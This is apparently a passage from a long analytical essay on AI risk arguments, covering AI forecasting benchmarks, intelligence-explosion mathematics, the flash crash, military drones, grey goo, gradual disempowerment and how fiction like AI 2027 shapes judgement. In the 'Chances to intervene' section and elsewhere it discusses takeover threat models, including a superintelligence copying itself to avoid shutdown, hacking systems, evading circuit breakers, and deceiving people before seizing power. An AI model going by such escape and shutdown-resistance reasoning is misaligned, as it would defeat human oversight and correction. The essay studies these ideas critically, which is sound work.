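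Weather forecasting is a good test of the argument because the atmosphere is chaotic. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its model's three-day forecasts are about as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones, which can give people an extra day of warning. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that the storm would hit the western Florida Panhandle, as Meszaros (2026) describes in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, and it came ashore there, near Destin. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that, as of September, the model had predicted that year's storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's forecasters.

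A better model let forecasters see a day further ahead without a new generation of satellites, so they had not yet reached the limit that chaos sets. But the gain was only a day. In the simplified calculation above, cutting the initial error by about 30% would achieve the same. The model also depends on satellites, aircraft and decades of weather records that people collected. Still, an extra day is very valuable to anyone who has to evacuate a city.

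Political and economic events are a more direct test, because Narayanan and Kapoor made a prediction about them. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how far the bots were behind:

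| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The lead in summer 2026 was so small that it could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.935), and four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found much the same for superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, on another set of questions. However, its human forecasts date from 2024, and the comparison relies on extrapolating from them.

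Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since the bots have matched people but not outperformed them. But anyone who had relied on the bots' scores in mid-2025 would have badly underestimated how fast they would catch up. The tie could mean that the bots will stop near the human level because little predictable is left, or that they are passing it on the way up.

*The copier line* gives another reason to suspect that the gains level off. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than if they had copied the market prices they were shown, and none demonstrably did better. The market price combines many people's judgements, though, so it is harder to beat than any one expert.

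Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%. By analogy with earlier advances in forecasting and chess, he estimates that if a market gives an event a 50% chance and the event then happens, the best possible AI would have given it 54% to 62% on average.

That gain looks small because the averages hide larger differences on individual questions. Suppose a forecaster divides such events into two equal groups and correctly gives one group a 64% chance and the other 36%. Most of the events that happen will come from the first group, and the forecaster's average for those that happen will be 54%. Anyone who could keep betting at even odds on events with a 64% chance would become rich. Alexander's gain could therefore be worth a great deal to a machine that sought power through money.

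Daniel Reeves, who has studied prediction markets, thinks forecasting is a poor guide to other skills. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he argues that AI may never be far better than people at forecasting but will eventually be far better at most things. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game whose outcome depends entirely on the order of the cards. A superintelligence couldn't be good at Candy Land, but we can't infer from that how good it would be at engineering.

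Speed may matter more than accuracy here, because a machine only as accurate as the best humans could still examine thousands of possible plans in the time a human team needs for a few. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He thinks using forecasts is the harder problem, because decision-makers also need to know why an event is likely and what would change its chances.

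### Whether intelligence can keep growing

Bostrom and Good expect a machine to improve itself until it is far more intelligent than people. If they are right, today's limits on persuasion or strategy may not hold for such a machine, though chaos would still limit what it could predict. Their argument assumes that each improvement makes the next one possible without too much extra effort. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who made this assumption explicit and called it the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design better AI.

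In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh gives a simple example of how self-improvement could level off. If a machine's first improvement adds half its original intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, it will keep improving forever but never become twice as intelligent as it was at the start. Walsh also cites the "complexity brake" of Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who thought problems might get harder faster than machines get better at solving them.

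Thorstad, who criticised the argument from instrumental convergence, doubts runaway growth for similar reasons. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. His best example is the computer chip, where the number of transistors doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace eventually took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also expects some part of the process to hold back the rest, just as a factory can run only as fast as its slowest machine.

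*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) works out exactly when repeated improvement would lead to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in a finite time. Let *Tₙ* be the time that the *n*th generation of AI takes and Δ*Aₙ* the improvement it brings. A singularity occurs only if

$$\sum_{n} T_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n}\Delta A_n = \infty$$

All the generations together must take a finite time, and their improvements must add up without limit. Walsh's machine fails the second condition however fast it works. The first condition fails if every generation takes at least a month, however large the improvements are. Experiments, chip factories and training runs matter here because each puts a minimum on how long a generation takes.

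Shrinking improvements don't always prevent a singularity, though. In one of the paper's examples, the improvements are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/*n*¹·⁰¹. Both conditions hold, so growth becomes infinite. But the generation times add up to about 100.6 times the first one. If the first generation took a year, the singularity would be about a century away.

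No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so the theorem is most useful for showing which assumptions matter. A machine could be dangerous without a singularity. If every generation took a month and doubled the machine's capability, it would fail the first condition and still improve about a thousandfold in ten months. Thorstad's and Walsh's arguments give reasons to doubt that such growth would last, but they don't show whether it would stop just above the human level or far above it.

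### Chances to intervene

Every route to power requires something from outside the machine, so people might hope to stop a dangerous machine by withholding what it needs. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints for intervention argument. Its supporters point out that people decide whether to build a superintelligence, automate the whole economy, let machines control weapons of mass destruction, or switch off a threatening machine. The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would need people for power and chips, much as people need plants for oxygen. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply notice the danger and turn the computers off.

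Swoboda and colleagues reply that most of these chances come too late. Once a superintelligence exists, it could earn money on the markets, win people over and hack into the systems it needed. It could also store copies of itself in many places, or become so much a part of power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage. People might then be afraid to act even if they saw the danger clearly.

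This reply depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. Because the definition covers persuasion and planning, Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the machine would probably find resources without human help. But being far better than people at these things may not be enough if a market has no more money to win or a guard can't be persuaded, whatever is offered. In several of their examples, people also help the machine without realising it. That makes intervention harder, but it gives people something to look for, such as an unexplained account that keeps renting computers.

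They are more hopeful about stopping before anyone builds a superintelligence, but they see two obstacles. Developers might not recognise that their next system is dangerous, since new abilities have often surprised them, and competing companies might not agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

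Narayanan and Kapoor favour precautions that don't depend on spotting the dangerous moment. Under the principle of "least privilege", which they take from computer security, a program gets access only to what it needs for its task. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it exceeds a set limit, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Both restrict access to the accounts, networks and machines that a harmful plan would need, whether it comes from a superintelligence or an ordinary thief. They also make AI less useful, for example by preventing an assistant from spending money to book a flight.

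## Machine dangers that need no superior mind

Machines can do serious harm without superior intelligence if they act too fast, if armies have enough of them, if they can copy themselves, or if people come to depend on them. In 2010, for example, US stock exchanges had an unplanned crash that no intelligent machine had caused, and afterwards they began automatically halting trade in individual shares. Someone who thinks intelligence is the main danger can accept this and still answer that people usually manage to correct such harms, because nothing is working against the correction.

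### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points and then regained much of the loss. According to CNNMoney (2010), the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value.

In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, traced the crash to a mutual fund company. To protect itself against a fall in the shares it held, the company set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The table gives the sequence of events, mostly from passages of the official report that Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues reproduce in *The Flash Crash*.

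| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling contracts worth about $4.1 billion in total |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini's price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of that morning's level, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 other securities go through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
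| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

The program's only rule was to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If traders exchanged 100,000 contracts in one minute, it would target sales of 9,000 in the next. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon much of it came from other programs. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's description of a "hot potato" effect, in which high-frequency traders rapidly bought contracts and resold them to each other. If this doubled the volume, the selling program would target sales of 18,000 contracts, even though no more people wanted to own them.

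The trouble spread because some other programs bought the falling E-mini and sold the matching shares, which pushed share prices down too. Many firms then stopped trading to protect themselves. This was sensible for each firm, but it left some orders to be filled only at the token prices that firms post far from the real price. According to the excerpts on TraderPlanet, shares changed hands for as little as a penny and as much as $100,000.

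None of these programs had to do anything unusual. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the fastest firms' trading that day with their trading on the three days before and found that the pattern did not change when prices fell. Together, these firms and the slower dealers never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000.

A slightly more intelligent selling program would have made the crash less likely, because it would have slowed its selling as the price fell. A hostile trader could use intelligence to make such a crash worse, for example by selling when buyers were scarcest. But even a brilliant trader would need something like the fund's $4.1 billion order to move the market that far.

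The damage was also mostly reversible. Exchanges cancelled trades that were more than 60% away from a reference price, though sales at half the reference price stood. Later that month, Hamilton (2010) reported that regulators expected exchanges to propose circuit breakers for individual stocks. Wiener worried about machines that finish acting before people understand what they are doing, and this worry is more serious for weapons, because an explosion can't be undone.

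### Armed drones

One drone carrying a grenade has little physical power, but an army with enough of them has a great deal. Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, cites Ukrainian figures for September 2026 that attribute to drones 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or too badly wounded to return, or about 70%. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports that Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov put the drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95%.

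The casualty figures come from one side in the war. Ukraine's defence ministry says it has video of every hit, but its units earn points for verified hits and can exchange them for more drones, so they have a reason to claim as many hits as they can. The change in Russian tactics is evidence that doesn't depend on the count. A spokesman for Ukraine's forces said in September that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults because drones could hit anything within about 20 kilometres of the front.

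Short-range drones caused 562 of the 2,433 civilian casualties that UN monitors verified in Ukraine in September, according to EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026). Long-range missiles and drones caused more than half of the total.

People still fly many of these drones by remote control, but both armies also use AI. The Ukrainian news agency UNN explains in *Without GPS and Constant Communication* (2026) that AI helps drones to navigate, recognise targets and correct their course when the enemy jams their signals, but cannot yet fully replace the operator. A Radio Liberty report by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko has a bolder headline, quoting the words "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator." These accounts may be compatible, because a drone that picks out a vehicle a kilometre away and steers itself into it needs no operator for the final approach,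 but somebody still has to launch it and decide where to send it.

The drones in Ukraine kill in large numbers with hardly any intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense, because recognising a vehicle is a narrow capability. More intelligence would help them ignore decoys, work together and choose more important targets. AI could also take on command. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, has warned that AI might take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027. But even a very capable AI commander would need factories to supply batteries, motors and explosives.

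Nobody has corrected this harm the way exchanges corrected theirs, because people on both sides intend it. Each side's engineers also look for ways around the other's defences, so soldiers face an intelligent opponent that adapts, but the intelligence is that of other people. Jamming cut the link between pilot and drone, so engineers gave drones AI guidance, which jamming may not stop. LB.ua's *Development Can No Longer Be Stopped* (2026) discusses whether dummy targets could fool the AI.

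### Grey goo

The most extreme example of a mindless machine threat is hypothetical. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined molecular machines that could copy themselves using the materials around them. If these machines escaped and could use ordinary matter, they might consume every living thing. This scenario became known as grey goo.

The danger comes from doubling. If each machine takes a time τ (tau) to make one copy, a single machine becomes

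$$N(t)=2^{t/\tau}$$

machines after time *t*. Drexler supposed that copying took 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 doublings, which makes about 69 billion machines. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, though he added that they would run out of ingredients long before then.

Machines that copy themselves could be dangerous without being intelligent. Drexler remarked that machines able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass. Smallpox, a virus with no mind, also spread by copying itself, and it killed many of Cortés's enemies.

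Drexler later regretted the idea's fame. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he complained that talk of runaway machines had hindered rational debate about nanotechnology and distracted people from serious questions, including competition between countries. He and Chris Phoenix argued in a paper that year that factories for molecular products would be simpler and more efficient if they did not copy themselves. They also doubted that the goo could consume everything. University of Toronto Magazine illustrates their reason with a dandelion and a lion, whose chemistry differs so much that one machine could hardly consume both.

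They did not show that grey goo was impossible. They mainly argue that engineers have no good reason to build it, which is less reassuring about somebody who wants to cause harm. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Phoenix was director of research, calls grey goo unlikely but still possible in *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology*.

Intelligence would help the goo with the problem that Phoenix and Drexler identified. A replicator that met chemistry it couldn't use might redesign itself or look for a better place to feed, where a mindless one would stop. In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), swarms of tiny machines can learn, so they hunt their victims instead of spreading like a chemical accident. But intelligence wouldn't provide energy or raw materials where there were none, and it would do little to speed up doubling, which depends on how fast the machinery works.

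### Losing influence without an opponent

Samuel Butler thought people might become servants of machines simply by relying on them more each year. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a modern argument of this kind. They think people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI improved only step by step and no AI system ever schemed to take power. Their reasoning has six steps:

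1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Some of these systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
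5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its profits to change the law.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to secure even food and shelter.

The second step is the most original. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labour has made up about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore have to please people who earn wages. Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A dictator with robot police would no longer have to worry that the army will refuse to fire on a crowd.

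A state that lives on oil money needs its citizens less. It can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing ordinary people, and citizens who pay no tax tend to have less say. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lived on taxes from AI companies to have similarly little reason to listen to voters.

Competition can push people to hand control to machines even when no machine is scheming to take it. A firm that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fear falling behind its rivals. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent behind it and no single defining event.

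This threat needs capable machines, since nobody would replace a good accountant with a bad one. But the machines don't have to be better than people if they are much cheaper, and they don't have to want anything. More intelligent AI could take over more jobs, and its decisions would be harder for people to check. Who owned the machines and who received the income from them would still depend on law and politics.

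In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and overlook that people would fight back. Workers who lose their jobs may strike, vote for new laws or smash the machines, as English textile workers did in 1811 and 1812. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička also thinks countries would respond differently, because the European Union, for example, protects workers more than the United States does. A single worldwide slide into powerlessness therefore seems unlikely to him.

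Jedlička is right that the scenario makes people too passive, but several of his examples show only that people resist. He grants that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, and textile workers at least lived in a society that still needed labour. A strike works because an employer loses something when people stop work. If AI can do the same work, the employer loses much less, so the kind of resistance he expects might be weakest when people need it most. His point about different countries is harder to answer, because it depends on whether a country that limited AI could still compete with others, or at least defend itself.

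### Whether people can correct the harm

Machines can do harm without superior minds, so the case for stressing intelligence has to rest on a narrower point, that a mindless machine can't respond when people interfere with it. The selling program of 2010 kept selling as buyers ran out, and it would have set off the new circuit breakers just as blindly. A machine that understood the circuit breakers might have sold just slowly enough to avoid setting them off.

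If a hazard does 100 units of harm in its first year, and people halve the yearly harm each year by fixing the worst of what remains, the total stays below 200 however long the hazard lasts. If an opponent finds a way around every fix, the harm stays at 100 a year, and the total passes 200 in the third year and keeps growing. An opponent that hides what it is doing, as the machine in Bostrom's account does, may also keep people from starting repairs at all.

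This is a good argument, but it doesn't show that the opponent must be a superior mind. Natural selection can produce adaptation without any intelligence. If doctors use the same antibiotic for long enough, bacteria will evolve to survive it. In Ukraine, human engineers work out the adaptations, and the drones only have to carry them out. People also have to survive a disaster to learn from it. A large enough nuclear weapons accident could leave nobody to correct the mistake, even if a faulty component had caused it.

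Gradual disempowerment is the hardest case for the argument because people would be losing their means of correcting the problem. After the flash crash, regulators had as much authority as before, and exchanges had to obey them. In the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues, people would have to rely on votes, strikes, purchases and refusals to obey, all of which would be getting weaker.

Some corrections could move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on the government for money while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. Companies that profited from AI would also have good reason to oppose limits on it, and plenty of money for lawyers and lobbyists. People might therefore resist a correction even if no machine did.

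People could probably correct a gradual loss of influence if they acted early, while employers still needed workers and governments still needed taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the loss with measures such as AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. Wages, which most people would notice first, could be misleading, because in one simplified model in their paper, wages rise early in automation and collapse before machines have taken over all the work.

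## How the framing affects public judgement, expert debate and law

People are more likely to correct a danger from machines early if they are looking for it. Stories about brilliant machines could make people look for a takeover and miss a slow loss of human influence, or make them dismiss a takeover as something from a film. Psychologists have good evidence that vivid scenarios distort judgements of probability, but the evidence that stories about AI have changed public opinion is much weaker.

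### Treating a film as a precedent

Yudkowsky has complained that more than half the time he brings up advanced AI, the first thing he hears about is the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he argues that people treat these stories as historical cases. They don't believe the films, and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack in the story. But when he asks them to suppose that somebody builds a very clever AI, they may object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had really happened on another planet.

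Writers make up the events in a film to entertain people, so those events aren't evidence of what would really happen. Yudkowsky admits that he has treated fiction as evidence himself. During a discussion about whether linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, somebody cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who is technologically advanced but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character as if he were real.

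Storytellers also have to settle details that a forecaster can leave unknown or describe with probabilities. Yudkowsky thinks the hardest part of answering a big question is working out which possibilities deserve attention. Singling out one of a million equally likely futures would take about 20 yes-or-no questions, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will keep people in pods, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped nearly all of those questions.

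He objects to such films partly because they make people picture robot armies when they should be thinking about superintelligence. But *Colossus* could just as easily have taught people to expect a superior mind, and an expectation taken from the film would be no better founded. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a takeover story of their own in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about an AI called Sable. They argue their case separately, so the story doesn't have to serve as evidence, but it may still affect how likely readers think a takeover is.

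### Why extra detail persuades

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people respect one of the simplest rules of probability. Two things can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They then chose whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the shorter description must be at least as probable, but 85% of the students chose the longer one. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy and attributed it to people judging how well a description fits their picture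 of Linda.

Experts make the same mistake about world events. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman gave questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension, and their average was 0.47%. The second forecast could come true only if the first did, but it seemed more than three times as likely because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension. *Conjunction Fallacy*, another essay by Yudkowsky, points out that each group saw only one version, so the analysts who read about the suspension alone had no reason to think it meant a suspension without an invasion.

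Students made a similar error when estimating the chance of a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. They gave 2.2% for such a flood somewhere in North America, but 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake in California.

The experiment closest to stories about thinking machines is about a murder. Tversky and Kahneman described Mr P., a convicted smuggler under police investigation again, and asked students to rank the possible findings by likelihood. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the possibility was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. Mr P. could have killed for other reasons, such as revenge, so adding the motive could only make the event less probable.

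A machine with a mind can also have a motive. "An AI kills everyone" includes accidents, orders from a madman and deliberate attacks by the machine. "An AI kills everyone to stop them switching it off" covers only some of those cases, but it probably sounds more likely to many people. This is only a guess from Tversky and Kahneman's results, because they didn't ask about machines.

People can often avoid the conjunction fallacy when they have a reason to think harder. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement about Linda they would bet on, the share who got it wrong fell to 56%. It was 36% among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated the statements on a scale. *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2009) found that small payments reduced the error and letting people consult each other reduced it much further.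 Readers of a takeover story rarely have a financial incentive to judge it correctly or a chance to consult others.

### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a takeover scenario by a team that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research until its systems are far more intelligent than people. In one ending, the United States races to stay ahead of China and lets the AI run more and more of the economy, including robot factories. As in *Colossus*, people give the machine most of its physical power, though in *AI 2027* it deceives them first. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the company slows down and people keep control.

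The *AI 2027* team calls predicting superhuman AI an "impossible task" and compares it with predicting how a third world war would go. It still thinks trying is worthwhile, for the same reason that the US military plays out possible wars over Taiwan. Writing the whole story forced the team to notice questions it would have missed, and specific predictions let other people check later who was right. Readers can already start checking, because the first part of the story covers 2025 and 2026. In a forum post introducing the story, Kokotajlo wrote that the team was highly uncertain but hoped the story would "rhyme with reality" closely enough to help people prepare. He told the Lawfare podcast that too few people were thinking about superintelligence, and that hardly any were doing it through concrete stories.

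The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, thinks the format misleads people. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he writes that the future is very unlikely to go exactly as described, and he complains that the team gives no odds for other scenarios. He compares readers' reactions with those in the Linda experiment.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander had already warned readers not to treat the dates as the team's central estimate. He suggested reading AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning the team thought things would probably go more slowly. By the time of publication, Kokotajlo thought the intelligence explosion was as likely to come after 2028 as before it, though 2027 was still the single most likely year. The most likely year can still be improbable, just as seven is the most likely total on two dice but comes up in only one roll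 in six.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by MIRI, the institute Soares leads, is sympathetic to the AI 2027 scenario but argues that events in it go unrealistically smoothly. Wars, arrests, tariffs and new laws disrupt real projects, and people who plan as if nothing will go wrong usually finish late. Some surprises would speed AI up, but the piece argues that others could slow it down by much more.

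This criticism rests on multiplying probabilities. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened, the whole story has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰). Readers who find every step believable may think the ending is about 90% likely.

A scenario can also make people underestimate a danger. Suppose machines could take over in 20 independent ways, each with a 2% chance of happening. The chance of at least one happening is 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰), but a story can follow only one of them. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios underestimate the chance of outcomes that can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. A reader who finds a hole in the plot of *AI 2027* has ruled out one route to a takeover, but may wrongly conclude that any takeover is nearly impossible.

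Stories like *AI 2027* are better for finding out what might happen than for judging how likely it is. Tversky and Kahneman thought much the same about scenarios in general.

### Do the stories change opinion?

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, tested whether science fiction affects what people think of autonomous weapons. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse them of frightening the public with pop culture. In a 2018 experiment described in Good Authority, Carpenter and Young asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half the sample answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. Carpenter and Young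 also varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots".

Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened this opposition among the keenest fans. Causation between viewing and opposition could go in either direction, since people who already worry about technology may enjoy films about it. The reminder's effect is better evidence that science fiction influences opinion, because participants were randomly assigned to receive it, but it appeared only in a small part of the sample. When people explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Carpenter concluded from an earlier survey that people fear these weapons because they are frightening in themselves.

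People's practical objections to autonomous weapons are often that the machines aren't clever enough. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of misidentifying targets affected opinion similarly in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

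Critics of talk about AI causing extinction often say it distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all the items would sound alike.

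The table shows the effect of reading the items about survival, compared with reading nothing, in points on the scale shown. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests.

| What participants rated | Scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to threaten human survival | 1–5 | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
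| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
| How serious present harms would be | 1–10 | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| How likely present harms are | 1–10 | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points looks like distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In February, reading about extinction even made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

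These results are strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. They are less informative about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinion immediately after people read five short items, and collected their data before public attention to AI risk surged in 2026.

Stories about superintelligence might affect which subjects experts find easy to discuss. One researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

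The public seems more concerned about nearer dangers than about extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71% of American adults worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% worried that people would use it to stir up political chaos. In the survey of registered voters that Jain described, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The comparison is rough because the first poll asked what people worried about, while the second asked what they thought was likely.

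Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health than when they deal with extinction. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to see themselves in a story about extinction.

### The Terminator as a reason not to worry

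People who think the danger is exaggerated also use the Terminator. LeCun and Zador put it in the title of their article arguing against fear of an AI takeover. When Emma Hoes announced her results on social media, she wrote that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts her finding but objects to the phrase, which makes the fear sound silly without giving an argument against it.

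It is a mistake to dismiss a danger because it resembles a film, or to believe in it because of one, since a plot is not evidence either way. Films about pandemics, asteroid strikes and nuclear war have not made any of these less likely.

Some critics argue that a speculative danger shouldn't take attention from actual ones. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and described existential-risk stories as fearmongering. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. By this standard, people can't dismiss a danger just because it is hypothetical, since fire drills also prepare people for a hypothetical fire. But the reply doesn't establish how probable an AI disaster is. Since anyone can invent terrible disasters, critics can reasonably ask for some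 evidence before governments spend much money guarding against one.

### Where experts disagree

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) investigated which steps in the argument divide experts. It used guests' statements from the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview series often about technology, between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. A third model compared the two versions and produced the final one. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a value judgement or a definition.

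This produced 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models then compared every pessimistic conclusion with every optimistic one by a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. For these pairs, the models looked for the root disagreements, meaning those that don't follow from another disagreement.

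| Type of claim | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The speakers disagreed unusually often about what AI will be able to do and what would follow. If disagreement were spread evenly, the two columns would match. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects progress to be gradual enough for people to add safeguards as they go, and expects well-behaved AI systems to help contain the others. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep changing themselves and thinks people would get no second chance after a failure.

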